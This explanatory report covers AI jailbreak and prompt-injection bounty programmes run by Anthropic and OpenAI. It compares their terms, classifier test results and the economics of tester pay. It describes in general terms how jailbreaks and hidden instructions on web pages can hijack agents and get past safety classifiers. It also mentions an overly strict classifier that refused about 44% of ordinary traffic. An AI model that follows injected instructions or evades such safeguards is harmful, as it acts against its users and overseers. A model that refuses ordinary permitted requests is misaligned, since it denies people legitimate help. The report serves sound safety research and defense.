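# Bounties, early access and unpaid testing: how AI developers reward outsiders for finding safety flaws

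## What a scheme for outside testers has to settle

In external red-teaming, a company lets outsiders deliberately try to make its AI model, or the protections around it, fail, so that it can fix weaknesses or at least learn of them. Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every model, red-teaming lets testers adapt their approach to how a particular system behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, counts this adaptability as a key advantage but also reports doubts about the method's reliability. Results depend on the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attempts and the tools available, and a red team can miss whole classes of risk.

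Developers test their own models before release, but they also use outside testers, partly because no staff is large or varied enough to test everything. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, start from the premise that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially when customers use a model in ways nobody planned for. Outsiders add subject knowledge, unfamiliar methods, speed and independence.

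Independence also matters for trust. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares a developer that evaluates its own product to a company that audits its own accounts, and outsiders have little reason to trust either result, however careful the work. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both the generative-AI profile of NIST, the US standards agency, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI call for independent outside assessors under certain conditions. A paid scheme only partly addresses the concern, because the developer usually still writes the rules, judges the reports and pays the testers.

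### The vocabulary

Five words recur in the rules of these schemes, and a harmless example can illustrate all five. In this example, a restaurant chain builds a cooking assistant on a large language model and wants it to keep the chain's sauce recipes secret.

A **safeguard** is anything the chain adds to prevent the unwanted use, such as training the assistant to decline when a customer asks for a recipe. A **classifier** is a safeguard in the form of a second, smaller AI system that reads the customer's messages and the assistant's answers and blocks any exchange that seems to give a recipe away.

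A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. For example, the customer might ask for a short play in which an old chef dictates the barbecue sauce recipe to an apprentice. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a jailbreak test measures whether a model behaves worse when somebody disguises the request. If the assistant gives the recipe to anyone who asks, the chain has a safety problem that doesn't involve a jailbreak.

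A **universal jailbreak** works across a wide range of forbidden requests. For example, if a model is supposed to keep a recipe book secret, a prompt asking for a play would be a universal jailbreak if it could extract most of the recipes with only the name of the sauce changed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, similarly defines it as a strategy that consistently gets past safeguards on a majority of the target questions in one domain. A bounty can set the bar higher than a majority.

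In a **prompt injection** attack, the customer is the victim. The assistant reads a supplier's web page to compare prices, and the page contains hidden instructions to add forty jars of mustard to the order.

### From browser bugs to chatbots

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. The browser company Netscape started one in 1995, and Katie Moussouris, who later set up Microsoft's bounty, told Lawfare that it was the only one of note before Google's in 2010. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* reports that the usual reward stayed at roughly Netscape's $500 until then. Google offered $1,337, Mozilla responded with $3,000, and Google raised its offer to $31,337. In 2016 the US Department of Defense opened Hack the Pentagon to more than 1,400 hackers. The first flaw was reported after 13 minutes, and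 the programme ended with 138 reports and $75,000 in payments. Moussouris, who advised on it, had argued that an organisation should be able to trace a flaw to its cause, patch it and test the patch before it starts offering cash.

In 2021, Twitter extended bounties from security holes to harmful behaviour with what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. According to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), anyone with an account on the bounty platform HackerOne had one week to examine the model Twitter used to crop pictures and submit evidence of harm. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty and told entrants not to send bias reports there. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a similar separation in April 2023 but paid only for security flaws. OpenAI (2023) offered $200 for minor flaws and up to $20,000 for exceptional ones, but excluded jailbreaks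 on the grounds that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". TechTarget reported the exclusion at the launch, when researchers had recently been finding jailbreaks for ChatGPT. The reason is partly sound, because an engineer can often repair a security hole by changing code, whereas blocking one wording of a jailbreak may leave many others. But someone who found a serious jailbreak could only submit it through a feedback form, without a reward. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* still leaves jailbreaks out of the public offer, but the company now runs private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk.

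### Five terms

Every scheme for outside testers, including Twitter's and OpenAI's, has to settle five questions: who may take part, what access they get, what counts as a finding, what they are paid and what they may publish.

| Term | Twitter's image-cropping bounty (2021) | OpenAI's security bounty (from 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone with a HackerOne account | The public |
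| Access | The cropping model and its code | In-scope products, through the tester's own accounts |
| What counts | A harm, shown with code and a written case, scored by judges | A security flaw; jailbreaks excluded |
| Pay | $7,000 across five prizes | $200 to $20,000 per flaw |
| Publication | Allowed after a set delay | Only once OpenAI authorises it, with a target of 90 days |

A scheme can be open to anyone or limited to invited or vetted testers. An open scheme attracts more people and more unusual ideas, but also more worthless reports to sort through. Limiting entry, usually with a non-disclosure agreement as well, makes it easier for a company to show testers things it would not show the public.

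Testers' access can range from the finished product, as any customer sees it, to internal records and staff. Early access falls between these and lets testers use a model or safeguard before its public release. The level of access affects what testers can find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites studies suggesting that tests of a model's outputs alone detect too few risks, and notes that deeper access raises security concerns for the developer.

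How a scheme defines a finding probably shapes its results more than anything else. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. No company could pay for everything that fits this definition. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the scoring rubric as the hardest part of the contest, because it had to be concrete enough to rank entries but loose enough to include harms the organisers had not thought of.

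The wording of the instructions matters too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions that ranged from an open invitation to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with its own subcategories. They then turned five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each to an AI attacker, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Very broad and very exact descriptions of the risk both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between, and instructions that defined harm produced fewer. The attackers were models, so the size of these effects may not carry over to people, but human testers probably also look mostly for the kinds of flaws the rules describe.

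*Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms* (Kenway, François and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, distinguishes four forms of compensation. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reproduces this classification and applies it to five programmes. The last column of the table below adds who bears the cost of a null result, a round of testing in which testers don't find the flaw they were looking for.

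| Compensation | What the tester receives | Who bears the cost of a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-monetary | Credit, merchandise or other benefits, but no money | The tester |
| Bounty | Money per in-scope finding, generally not for a flaw somebody else has already reported | The tester |
| Contract | A fee for a specific service, whatever turns up | The company |
| Employment | A salary and benefits | The company |

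The same scheme sorts programmes by openness. Participation is either public or invite-only. Testing is "closed box" if testers use only publicly available resources, and "open box" if they get extra technical or organisational access, such as documentation or source code. The form of pay determines neither. Twitter offered cash prizes in a public, open-box programme, while OpenAI's private campaigns pay bounties to people it has selected.

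Kenway and colleagues describe a range of rules on publishing findings. Delayed full disclosure, at one end, lets testers publish after a fixed period without asking anyone. Non-disclosure is at the other end, and coordinated disclosure is in between. The publication rules will matter as much as the rewards to a tester who hopes to make a name from the work.

### The tester's calculation

Someone deciding whether to take part can put the terms into one rough sum:

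*expected gain = (chance of a qualifying find × reward) + value of reputation and access − (hours × value of an hour) − legal and account risk*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company offers $35,000 for a qualifying jailbreak and that a competent tester has a 2% chance of finding one in 40 hours of work. The expected reward is $700, or $17.50 an hour. A tester who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere would give up $2,000 to make the attempt and lose $1,300 on average, not counting reputation, access or risk. To break even on money alone, the tester would need about a 5.7% chance of success.

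The $700 is an average, since the tester gets either $35,000 or nothing for each attempt. Fifty such attempts would fill a working year of 2,000 hours, and if each were independent, the tester would still have about a 36% chance of earning nothing that year. *Bounty Everything*, for which Ellis and Stevens interviewed bounty hunters, describes this sort of insecurity as a feature of gig work. Actual software bounties also tend to be small. Popular Science put most of them closer to $200 than to $2,000.

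If fifty testers each make one attempt at the bounty, the company can expect to pay about $35,000 for 2,000 hours of skilled work, and it pays no rewards if all fifty fail. Hiring them at a flat $2,000 each would cost $100,000 whatever they found. The company could then assign testers to dull parts of the system and require a written account of what they tried, which a bounty hunter who found nothing has little reason to supply. But a flat fee gives testers less incentive to keep searching late in the week. If the company pays testers nothing, they bear the whole cost of their time.

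The 2% is unstable. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) models each discovery as less likely than the last by a constant factor. If each were half as likely as the last, the company would have to double the reward after every find to keep the expected payment the same. In the model of *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), hunters search harder when flaws are more likely to remain and when rewards are higher. Experts in that model ignore minor flaws once severe ones pay better for the effort.

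Google's records give some evidence that higher rewards bring in more reports of high-value flaws. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied a July 2024 change that raised the company's top rewards by up to 200%. Reports of high-value flaws increased over the following six months. Some came from veterans who shifted their attention, others from a small number of very productive newcomers. The total number of flaws also rose, by about 37% a month on average, but the statistical evidence that the higher rewards caused this rise was inconclusive. These were ordinary security flaws, and higher rewards may affect the search for universal jailbreaks differently.

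Reputation seems to matter less to bounty hunters than outsiders might guess. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, asked 159 software bounty hunters to rate what mattered to them. Money came first among the benefits, followed by learning and enjoyment; reputation came ninth of ten. The hunters put scope ahead of reward when choosing a programme, which fits the formula, since a wider scope raises the chance of a qualifying find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) allows the cost of searching to be negative for people who enjoy it, so a scheme that pays nothing can still be worth their time.

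An attempted jailbreak can look just like misuse to a company's monitoring, so a tester may lose an account or receive a lawyer's letter. A scheme can reduce this risk by offering safe harbour, a promise not to sue, ban or otherwise punish people who test in good faith and follow the rules. The bug hunters in Akgul and colleagues' study ranked safe harbour fifth of fifteen considerations in choosing a programme. It may matter even more to unpaid testers, who have no $35,000 reward to offset the loss of an account.

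## Anthropic's paid bounty for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pays for jailbreaks, a kind of flaw that OpenAI's public bounty excludes. When it announced the offer in August 2024, Michael Sellitto, its head of global affairs, said that many developers' bounties specifically excluded jailbreaks. In Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), he added that people broadly recognised that all deployed models could be jailbroken to some extent. Anthropic offered money only for universal jailbreaks. Paying for every jailbreak would have been expensive and not very informative.

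This restriction follows from the misuse Anthropic fears most. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that someone without expertise who wanted to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. A jailbreak that worked on only one question would leave that person stuck at the next. Anthropic says it isn't sure of this, because a single session might produce a plan that someone could then carry out without the model.

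### A higher reward for a narrower target

Before August 2024, Anthropic had an invite-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the August 2024 round added early access to a safeguard the company had not yet deployed. Anthropic then ran a second round until 18 May 2025, and four days later moved its testers into a standing programme (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (16 March 2026) gives the terms of that programme.

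| Round | Top reward | Target | Harms in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced August 2024 | $15,000 | An unreleased safeguard | High-risk areas such as CBRN weapons and cybersecurity |
| May 2025 | $25,000 | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CBRN weapons |
| Standing programme, terms of March 2026 | $35,000 | The live classifiers on Anthropic's most advanced model | Biological weapons |

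The top reward more than doubled in under two years while the list of eligible harms shrank. In its early-2026 risk report, Anthropic says it prioritizes biological threats with pandemic potential because an attacker would probably need many separate chemical attacks to do comparable damage. Under these terms, a tester who can defeat the safeguards on chemical weapons but not those on biological threats cannot earn a reward.

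The March 2026 terms appear to be still in force, though Anthropic has since added to them. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026) reports a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks, and Anthropic also ran a bounty round before it launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's own documents give different top rewards for what is plainly the same programme, with the risk report giving $45,000. A bonus for especially detailed answers might account for some of the difference, but Anthropic hasn't explained it.

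### From application to payment

Applicants fill in an online form, and Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first selection, for the 2024 round. The form asked about jailbreaking experience and included open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited the highest scorers.

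Accepted testers receive an invitation through HackerOne and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak (even one that Anthropic has fixed), the test questions, details of the models and classifiers, or the names of other testers.

The tester then opens a developer account and gets a free "model alias", a separate name for calling Anthropic's latest model with the classifiers that protect it in public use. In earlier rounds, testers got credits for Anthropic's ordinary service, and some people may have joined for the free credits. To exclude them, Cunningham and colleagues count only attempts by users whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time. Anthropic can monitor and train on everything a tester types into the alias, so it gets a record of failed attempts even from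 testers who earn nothing.

The task is to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, which Anthropic shows only to accepted testers. To mark the answers, Anthropic has a model without safeguards answer each question several times and turns the details that recur into a rubric. Suppose one question asked for a restaurant's secret sauce recipe, and the model without safeguards gave ten of the key details on average. A jailbroken answer would pass with five. In the later rounds that Cunningham and colleagues describe, eight details would count as a strong pass and add a 5% bonus.

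Anthropic pays more when a jailbreak gets more questions answered and the answers are better. A jailbreak that works on only some of the eight questions can still earn money, which Anthropic says encourages people to take part. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic later raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut those for narrower ones. Anthropic judges every submission at its sole discretion, and the public terms describe no way to appeal.

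### Two tests with opposite results

The classifiers tested in the bounty are named after a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic uses a model to generate thousands of examples from the list and trains the classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier checked the request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it midway.

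Anthropic had people test this design twice, first by invitation in 2024 and then in a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025. The demonstration figures come from Anthropic's post on the method (2025).

| | 2024 bounty round | February 2025 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited from 800 applicants; 183 active | 339, with open entry |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours, in more than 300,000 chats |
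| Task | Ten CBRN questions | Eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry per report | An automatic grader |
| Full passes | None | Four, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

In the 2024 round, none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Nine contained answers that detailed to more than six questions. When the standard was raised to about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report met it on more than five questions. Many of the highest scores came from exploiting the marking scheme with answers that contained the right terms but would have been of little practical use.

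One report did look like a complete success at first. When Sharma and colleagues investigated, they found that the classifier had flagged the answer, but an engineering mistake in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the tester afterward. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the mistake.

On the third day of the demonstration, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first entrant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. No one passed all eight until the sixth day, and four entrants had done so by the end of the seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that the four shared $55,000, $25,000 more than Anthropic had promised.

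Anthropic describes the 339 people as participants, but its own chart and its 2025 safeguards report give 339 as the number who passed the first level. The count seems to leave out anyone who tried level one and failed, so the true success rate was probably lower than four in 339.

### Why the public test succeeded

Neither total effort nor average effort per person explains the difference, because both were lower in the public demonstration. The 2024 round averaged about 26 hours per active tester, and the demonstration about 11. The winners, however, spent much longer than average. According to the safeguards report, each needed at least 33 hours and their mean was 50, so the four successful entries took about 200 hours, or roughly 5% of the demonstration's total.

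Feedback was probably the largest advantage for entrants in the demonstration. They could submit an answer to the grader, learn whether it passed, change something and try again. Those who passed the sixth question needed at least 40 such rounds. A tester in 2024 usually had one retry. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader and could only check an answer by following its instructions, which is much slower and harder. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its defences.

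Open entry and the form of the prizes probably helped too. Anyone could try, including people whom the 2024 selection might have rejected. A prize for passing every level gives testers a reason to continue after a partial success, whereas the 2024 scale paid as soon as an answer reached half the unguarded detail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testers might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. The size of the prize probably mattered less, since $20,000 is not much more than $15,000. The first wins might have come when they did even without a prize, since 33 hours of work takes more than four days at eight hours a day.

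The targets differed as well. The 2024 prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it hardly practical to sell. The demonstration used different classifiers and questions, and some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others. In 2024, more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question and only four contained answers to the hardest. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much the open, prize-backed format contributed by itself.

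In the safeguards report, Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who earned a $26,000 reward for 50 hours of work would make $520 an hour. Averaged over all participants' estimated hours, the 2024 round paid about $20 an hour and the demonstration about $15.

### Later versions of the classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues report bounty results for four versions. They call a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

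| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, with a first check on the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. The rate of high-risk finds per attempt fell by nearly three-quarters from the first version to the last, but the number of finds is small. If the production version were exactly as weak as its two-stage predecessor, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one high-risk find about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the oldest version, the figure would be about 12%. The results are consistent with real progress, but the step from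 the third version to the fourth could easily be luck. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions partway through the series, which makes the versions harder to compare.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote.

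The zeros also depend on how a universal jailbreak is defined. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that no red-teamer has yet discovered one for the production version. That result counts only jailbreaks that answered all eight questions, although the paper's own definition requires just a majority. The one high-risk vulnerability answered more than five, so it would arguably count under that definition.

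### What thousands of hours without a find can show

A null result can put a limit on how easy a flaw is to find. Suppose testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then

*P(no finds) = e^(−rT)*

This chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so if a test of *T* hours finds nothing, the rate is below about 3/*T* with 95% confidence. For the 3,000 hours that Anthropic usually cites for the 2024 round, the upper limit is one find per 1,000 hours. For the 1,736 hours on the production version, it is one per 580 hours, so the newer and probably better system has the weaker statistical guarantee.

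Even one find per 1,000 hours is not very reassuring, because ten people working full time would put in 1,000 hours in two and a half weeks. The calculation also assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a find, but evidence from Anthropic's own tests contradicts this.

Testers vary widely in skill. Imagine that one tester in 100 can find a universal jailbreak in 50 hours on average, and that the other 99 never will. If all of them share 3,000 hours equally, the skilled testers contribute only 30 hours, and there is about a 55% chance that they find nothing, even though a skilled attacker would need little more than a working week on average. The limit of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours would still be correct as an average over all testers, but a company worried about a capable attacker needs to know how quickly the best testers can find one.

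According to *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the launch of Claude Opus 4, the research organisation FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak of that model's safeguards in a six-hour test. At an average of one find per 1,000 hours, the chance of success in six hours would be about 0.6%. Opus 4 had different classifiers from the 2024 prototype, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to it, but the case shows that an average is a poor guide to how quickly experts can find a jailbreak.

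Early dropouts weaken the limit further. The fastest winner of the public demonstration needed about 33 hours, which suggests that testers have to build up an attack over time. A tester who quits after four hours adds those hours to *T* but perhaps almost nothing to the chance of success. If the 2024 testers had each worked the average of 26 hours, none would have reached 33. Some presumably worked much longer, but Sharma and colleagues don't report each person's hours.

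Sharma and colleagues estimated the testers' hours from usage logs. They divided the logs into blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each tester was active, and chose a block length that matched the hours 69 testers had reported in a survey. They paid $50 per survey response regardless of the hours reported, but acknowledge that people may have overstated their time. If the true total were half the estimate, the limit on the rate would double.

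*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an outside comparison of several companies' models, presents null results more carefully. Its tests, which used both random search and expert guidance, found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. In such cases, the leaderboard puts a "greater than" sign in front of the estimated cost of a jailbreak to show how much searching has failed so far, rather than listing the model as unbreakable.

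### Secrecy and its price

Anthropic has a good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret. In the risk report, it describes the most likely form of the threat as someone using a highly effective universal jailbreak that is already public. A tester who published one would make it available to such a person. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that a deeper weakness can take weeks or months to repair. Even a jailbreak that no longer works may give attackers ideas for a variant. Publishing the test questions would also reveal which knowledge Anthropic considers most dangerous.

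The objection is that outsiders can't check how Anthropic handles the reports. Anthropic alone decides whether a jailbreak is new, universal and detailed enough to pay for, and a tester who disagrees can't publish the evidence. In May 2025 the company said, without giving a count, that its bounty and other red-teaming had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it had effective remedies for all of them. According to the risk report, an average of more than 100 hackers a month have been active since May 2025. That figure indicates how much testing goes on, but doesn't show how many reports Anthropic rejected or how long fixes took.

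The terms are also one-sided. Anthropic may store, use and publish whatever a tester submits, indefinitely, while the tester needs permission to discuss even a flaw that no longer exists. In the range of disclosure rules that Kenway and colleagues describe, this is close to complete non-disclosure. Researchers whose careers depend on publishing therefore gain little reputational benefit beyond being able to say they took part.

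Anthropic does publish some unflattering results, including the engineering mistake of 2024, the universal jailbreaks of the older classifiers and the success of experts outside the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues also thank FAR.AI and the British and American government institutes for AI testing for red-teaming various versions. But in each case Anthropic chose what to release. It could answer much of the objection without revealing any methods by regularly publishing how many reports it received, rejected and paid for, and how long a fix typically took.

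### The separate bounty for security flaws

Anthropic runs a separate bounty, public since May 2026, for ordinary flaws in its code and infrastructure. It closed its older channel for reporting such flaws and sent researchers to the new programme. The programme's policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks, harmful answers and factual errors by the model, and gives an email address for reporting them instead. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Every submission needs a working demonstration, and Anthropic may reject AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical.

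Anthropic's security policy gives researchers clearer protection than the public terms of the jailbreak bounty. It contains an explicit safe harbour against legal action, although Anthropic alone decides whether they acted in good faith. It also recognises a right to publish. Researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they disclose a flaw, but in the policy Anthropic treats publication as the normal outcome and asks them only to coordinate the timing.

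## OpenAI's separate bounties for biology, product safety and security

OpenAI runs three bounty programmes for outside reports, each with its own rules and payouts. A restricted programme covers jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. The other two are public. The safety bounty covers hidden instructions that make an AI agent act against its user, and the security bounty covers security flaws in the ordinary software around the models.

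| | Biology bounty | Safety bounty | Security bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Invited testers and vetted applicants | The public | The public |
| What counts | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Flaws in code and infrastructure |
| Highest reward | $50,000 | $7,500 | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |

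### The biology bounty

The first biology round opened in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the agent to answer all ten questions in a biology and chemistry challenge. The first team to get all ten answered using several prompts could win $10,000. Every attempt had to start from a clean chat, so testers couldn't prepare the model with a long conversation.

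Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes and added a rule that the prompt must not trigger moderation. This makes the task harder because OpenAI's safeguards have several layers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, describes tests in which experts got the model itself to fail on biology after sustained effort, but a separate classifier identified the serious cases. Under the bounty's rule, a jailbreak that such a classifier catches wouldn't win the main prize.

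| Round | Target | Questions | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000, first finder only |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000, first finder only |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five, biology | $25,000, first finder only |
| Ongoing from July 2026 | GPT-5.6, plus GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A set biology challenge | $50,000 per universal jailbreak |

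In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) dropped chemistry, the $10,000 prize and half the questions. Other things being equal, fewer questions make a full pass easier. If a prompt had an 80% chance of passing each question independently, it would pass all ten about 11% of the time and all five about 33% of the time. But OpenAI also limited the round to Codex Desktop, the desktop app for its coding agent, so a prompt that worked only in ordinary ChatGPT didn't qualify.

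In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The new terms offer this for "a universal jailbreak" and no longer require it to be the first, so several people can presumably win. The terms don't specify what happens if two testers find the same technique. OpenAI may also pay smaller amounts for partial successes, at its discretion.

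Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI accepts them on a rolling basis. They need a ChatGPT account and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the earlier rounds, that agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks for much the same reason as Anthropic. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that any model probably has some, and that OpenAI tries to make them slow and expensive to find. A bounty would therefore be most useful for showing how much work a successful jailbreak took.

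OpenAI doesn't seem to have published that figure, or the number of testers or winners, for any round. The safeguards chapter of the GPT-5.6 card covers tests by four private red-teaming organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute, but not the bounty. Anthropic's bounty results are incomplete but include the number of attempts and of successful jailbreaks. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had won the $25,000, or because somebody had and it wanted more such reports.

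It is also unclear which model testers now attack. In the July terms, OpenAI names GPT-5.6 and promises to tell researchers about later changes. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The overview credits internal and external jailbreak testing but doesn't mention the bounty.

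### What a first-finder prize is worth

The first three rounds paid only the first person or team to succeed. Suppose 100 equally skilled people enter and there is a 50% chance that at least one of them succeeds. Each is equally likely to be the winner, so each can expect

*50% × $25,000 ÷ 100 = $125*

For 40 hours of work, that comes to about $3 an hour.

Part of the loss comes from paying only the first entrant to succeed. For the group to have a 50% chance of success, each entrant working independently needs about a 0.69% chance. That chance would be worth $173 if OpenAI paid everyone who succeeded, so the possibility that someone else succeeds first lowers each entrant's expected payout by about $48.

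| Rule | Each entrant expects | OpenAI expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 to the first finder only | $125 | $12,500 |
| $25,000 to every finder | $173 | $17,300 |
| $50,000 to every finder | $345 | $34,500 |

If OpenAI pays every finder under the July 2026 terms, an entrant's expected payment nearly triples to $345, although the advertised reward only doubled. An expected payment of $345 is still poor pay for a week of skilled work.

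A first-finder prize also gives OpenAI and testers conflicting interests in the number of entrants. With 400 people of the same skill, the chance that somebody succeeds rises to about 94%, but each person's expected winnings fall to $59. OpenAI gains from the larger crowd and pays at most $25,000 in either case. Vetting applicants limits the crowding, but testers who don't know how many rivals they have can't properly calculate their expected winnings.

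The least realistic assumption is that all entrants are equally skilled. If one of the 100 entrants accounts for half of the group's chance of winning, that person can expect $6,250 and the other 99 about $63 each. A first-finder prize can therefore be worth pursuing for a few exceptional testers even when the average expected payout is very low. People who correctly judge that they aren't among the best have little financial reason to apply.

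The rule saves OpenAI from paying repeatedly for one jailbreak that several people have found or shared. But a second tester, who may have found a different weakness, has no claim to the main prize, has less reason to write a careful report, and can't publish the finding either. In the security bounty, OpenAI similarly credits only the first person to report a unique flaw. But a bug hunter who reports a flaw too late there can look for another, whereas a biology round had a single main prize.

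### The public safety bounty

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty that covers harms even when they involve no conventional security flaw. Most of its scope concerns agents, AI systems that can browse, send messages or run code for a user. The central case is a prompt injection that hijacks somebody else's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). Testers can also report an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or any other agent behaviour that could plausibly cause material harm.

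The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. The program's scope includes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to email, databases and other outside services. Anyone who tests such a connection must also follow the terms of the company that runs the outside service.

The bounty also covers answers that reveal proprietary information about how OpenAI's models reason, and ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban or bypassing automation checks. These flaws mostly threaten OpenAI rather than its users. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, makes the same point about the company's own security. If a user can reach data or features beyond their permissions, the report belongs in the security bounty. According to Infosecurity Magazine, a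 team responsible for both bounties sorts the reports and may move them between the two.

The safety bounty still excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are trivial, such as getting a model to use rude language or give information that is easy to find with a search engine. But neither the biology bounty nor the safety bounty clearly covers some serious jailbreaks, such as universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute found these in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours.

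OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This probably helps few people who report jailbreaks, since OpenAI originally excluded jailbreaks for lacking a discrete fix. The June essay argues that the company should pay for jailbreaks at least when they release dangerous information.

### The 50% rule

A prompt injection that hijacks another person's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. The June essay recommends a much lower threshold, or perhaps just one demonstrated case, because a flaw can do substantial damage even if a tester can reproduce it in only one scenario.

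The arithmetic supports this objection when an attacker can reach many people. Suppose a hidden instruction on a popular web page hijacks 1% of the agents that read it. If 100,000 agents visit the page, the attacker gets about 1,000 victims. An instruction that works 60% of the time but reaches only ten agents gets six. An attacker with one target may be able to retry. With a 5% success rate, 14 independent attempts give a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

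The essay's own example, a terrorist group that needs only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon, is less convincing because OpenAI applies the 50% rule to hijacked agents. It handles biological jailbreaks in the private programme, whose public terms set no minimum success rate.

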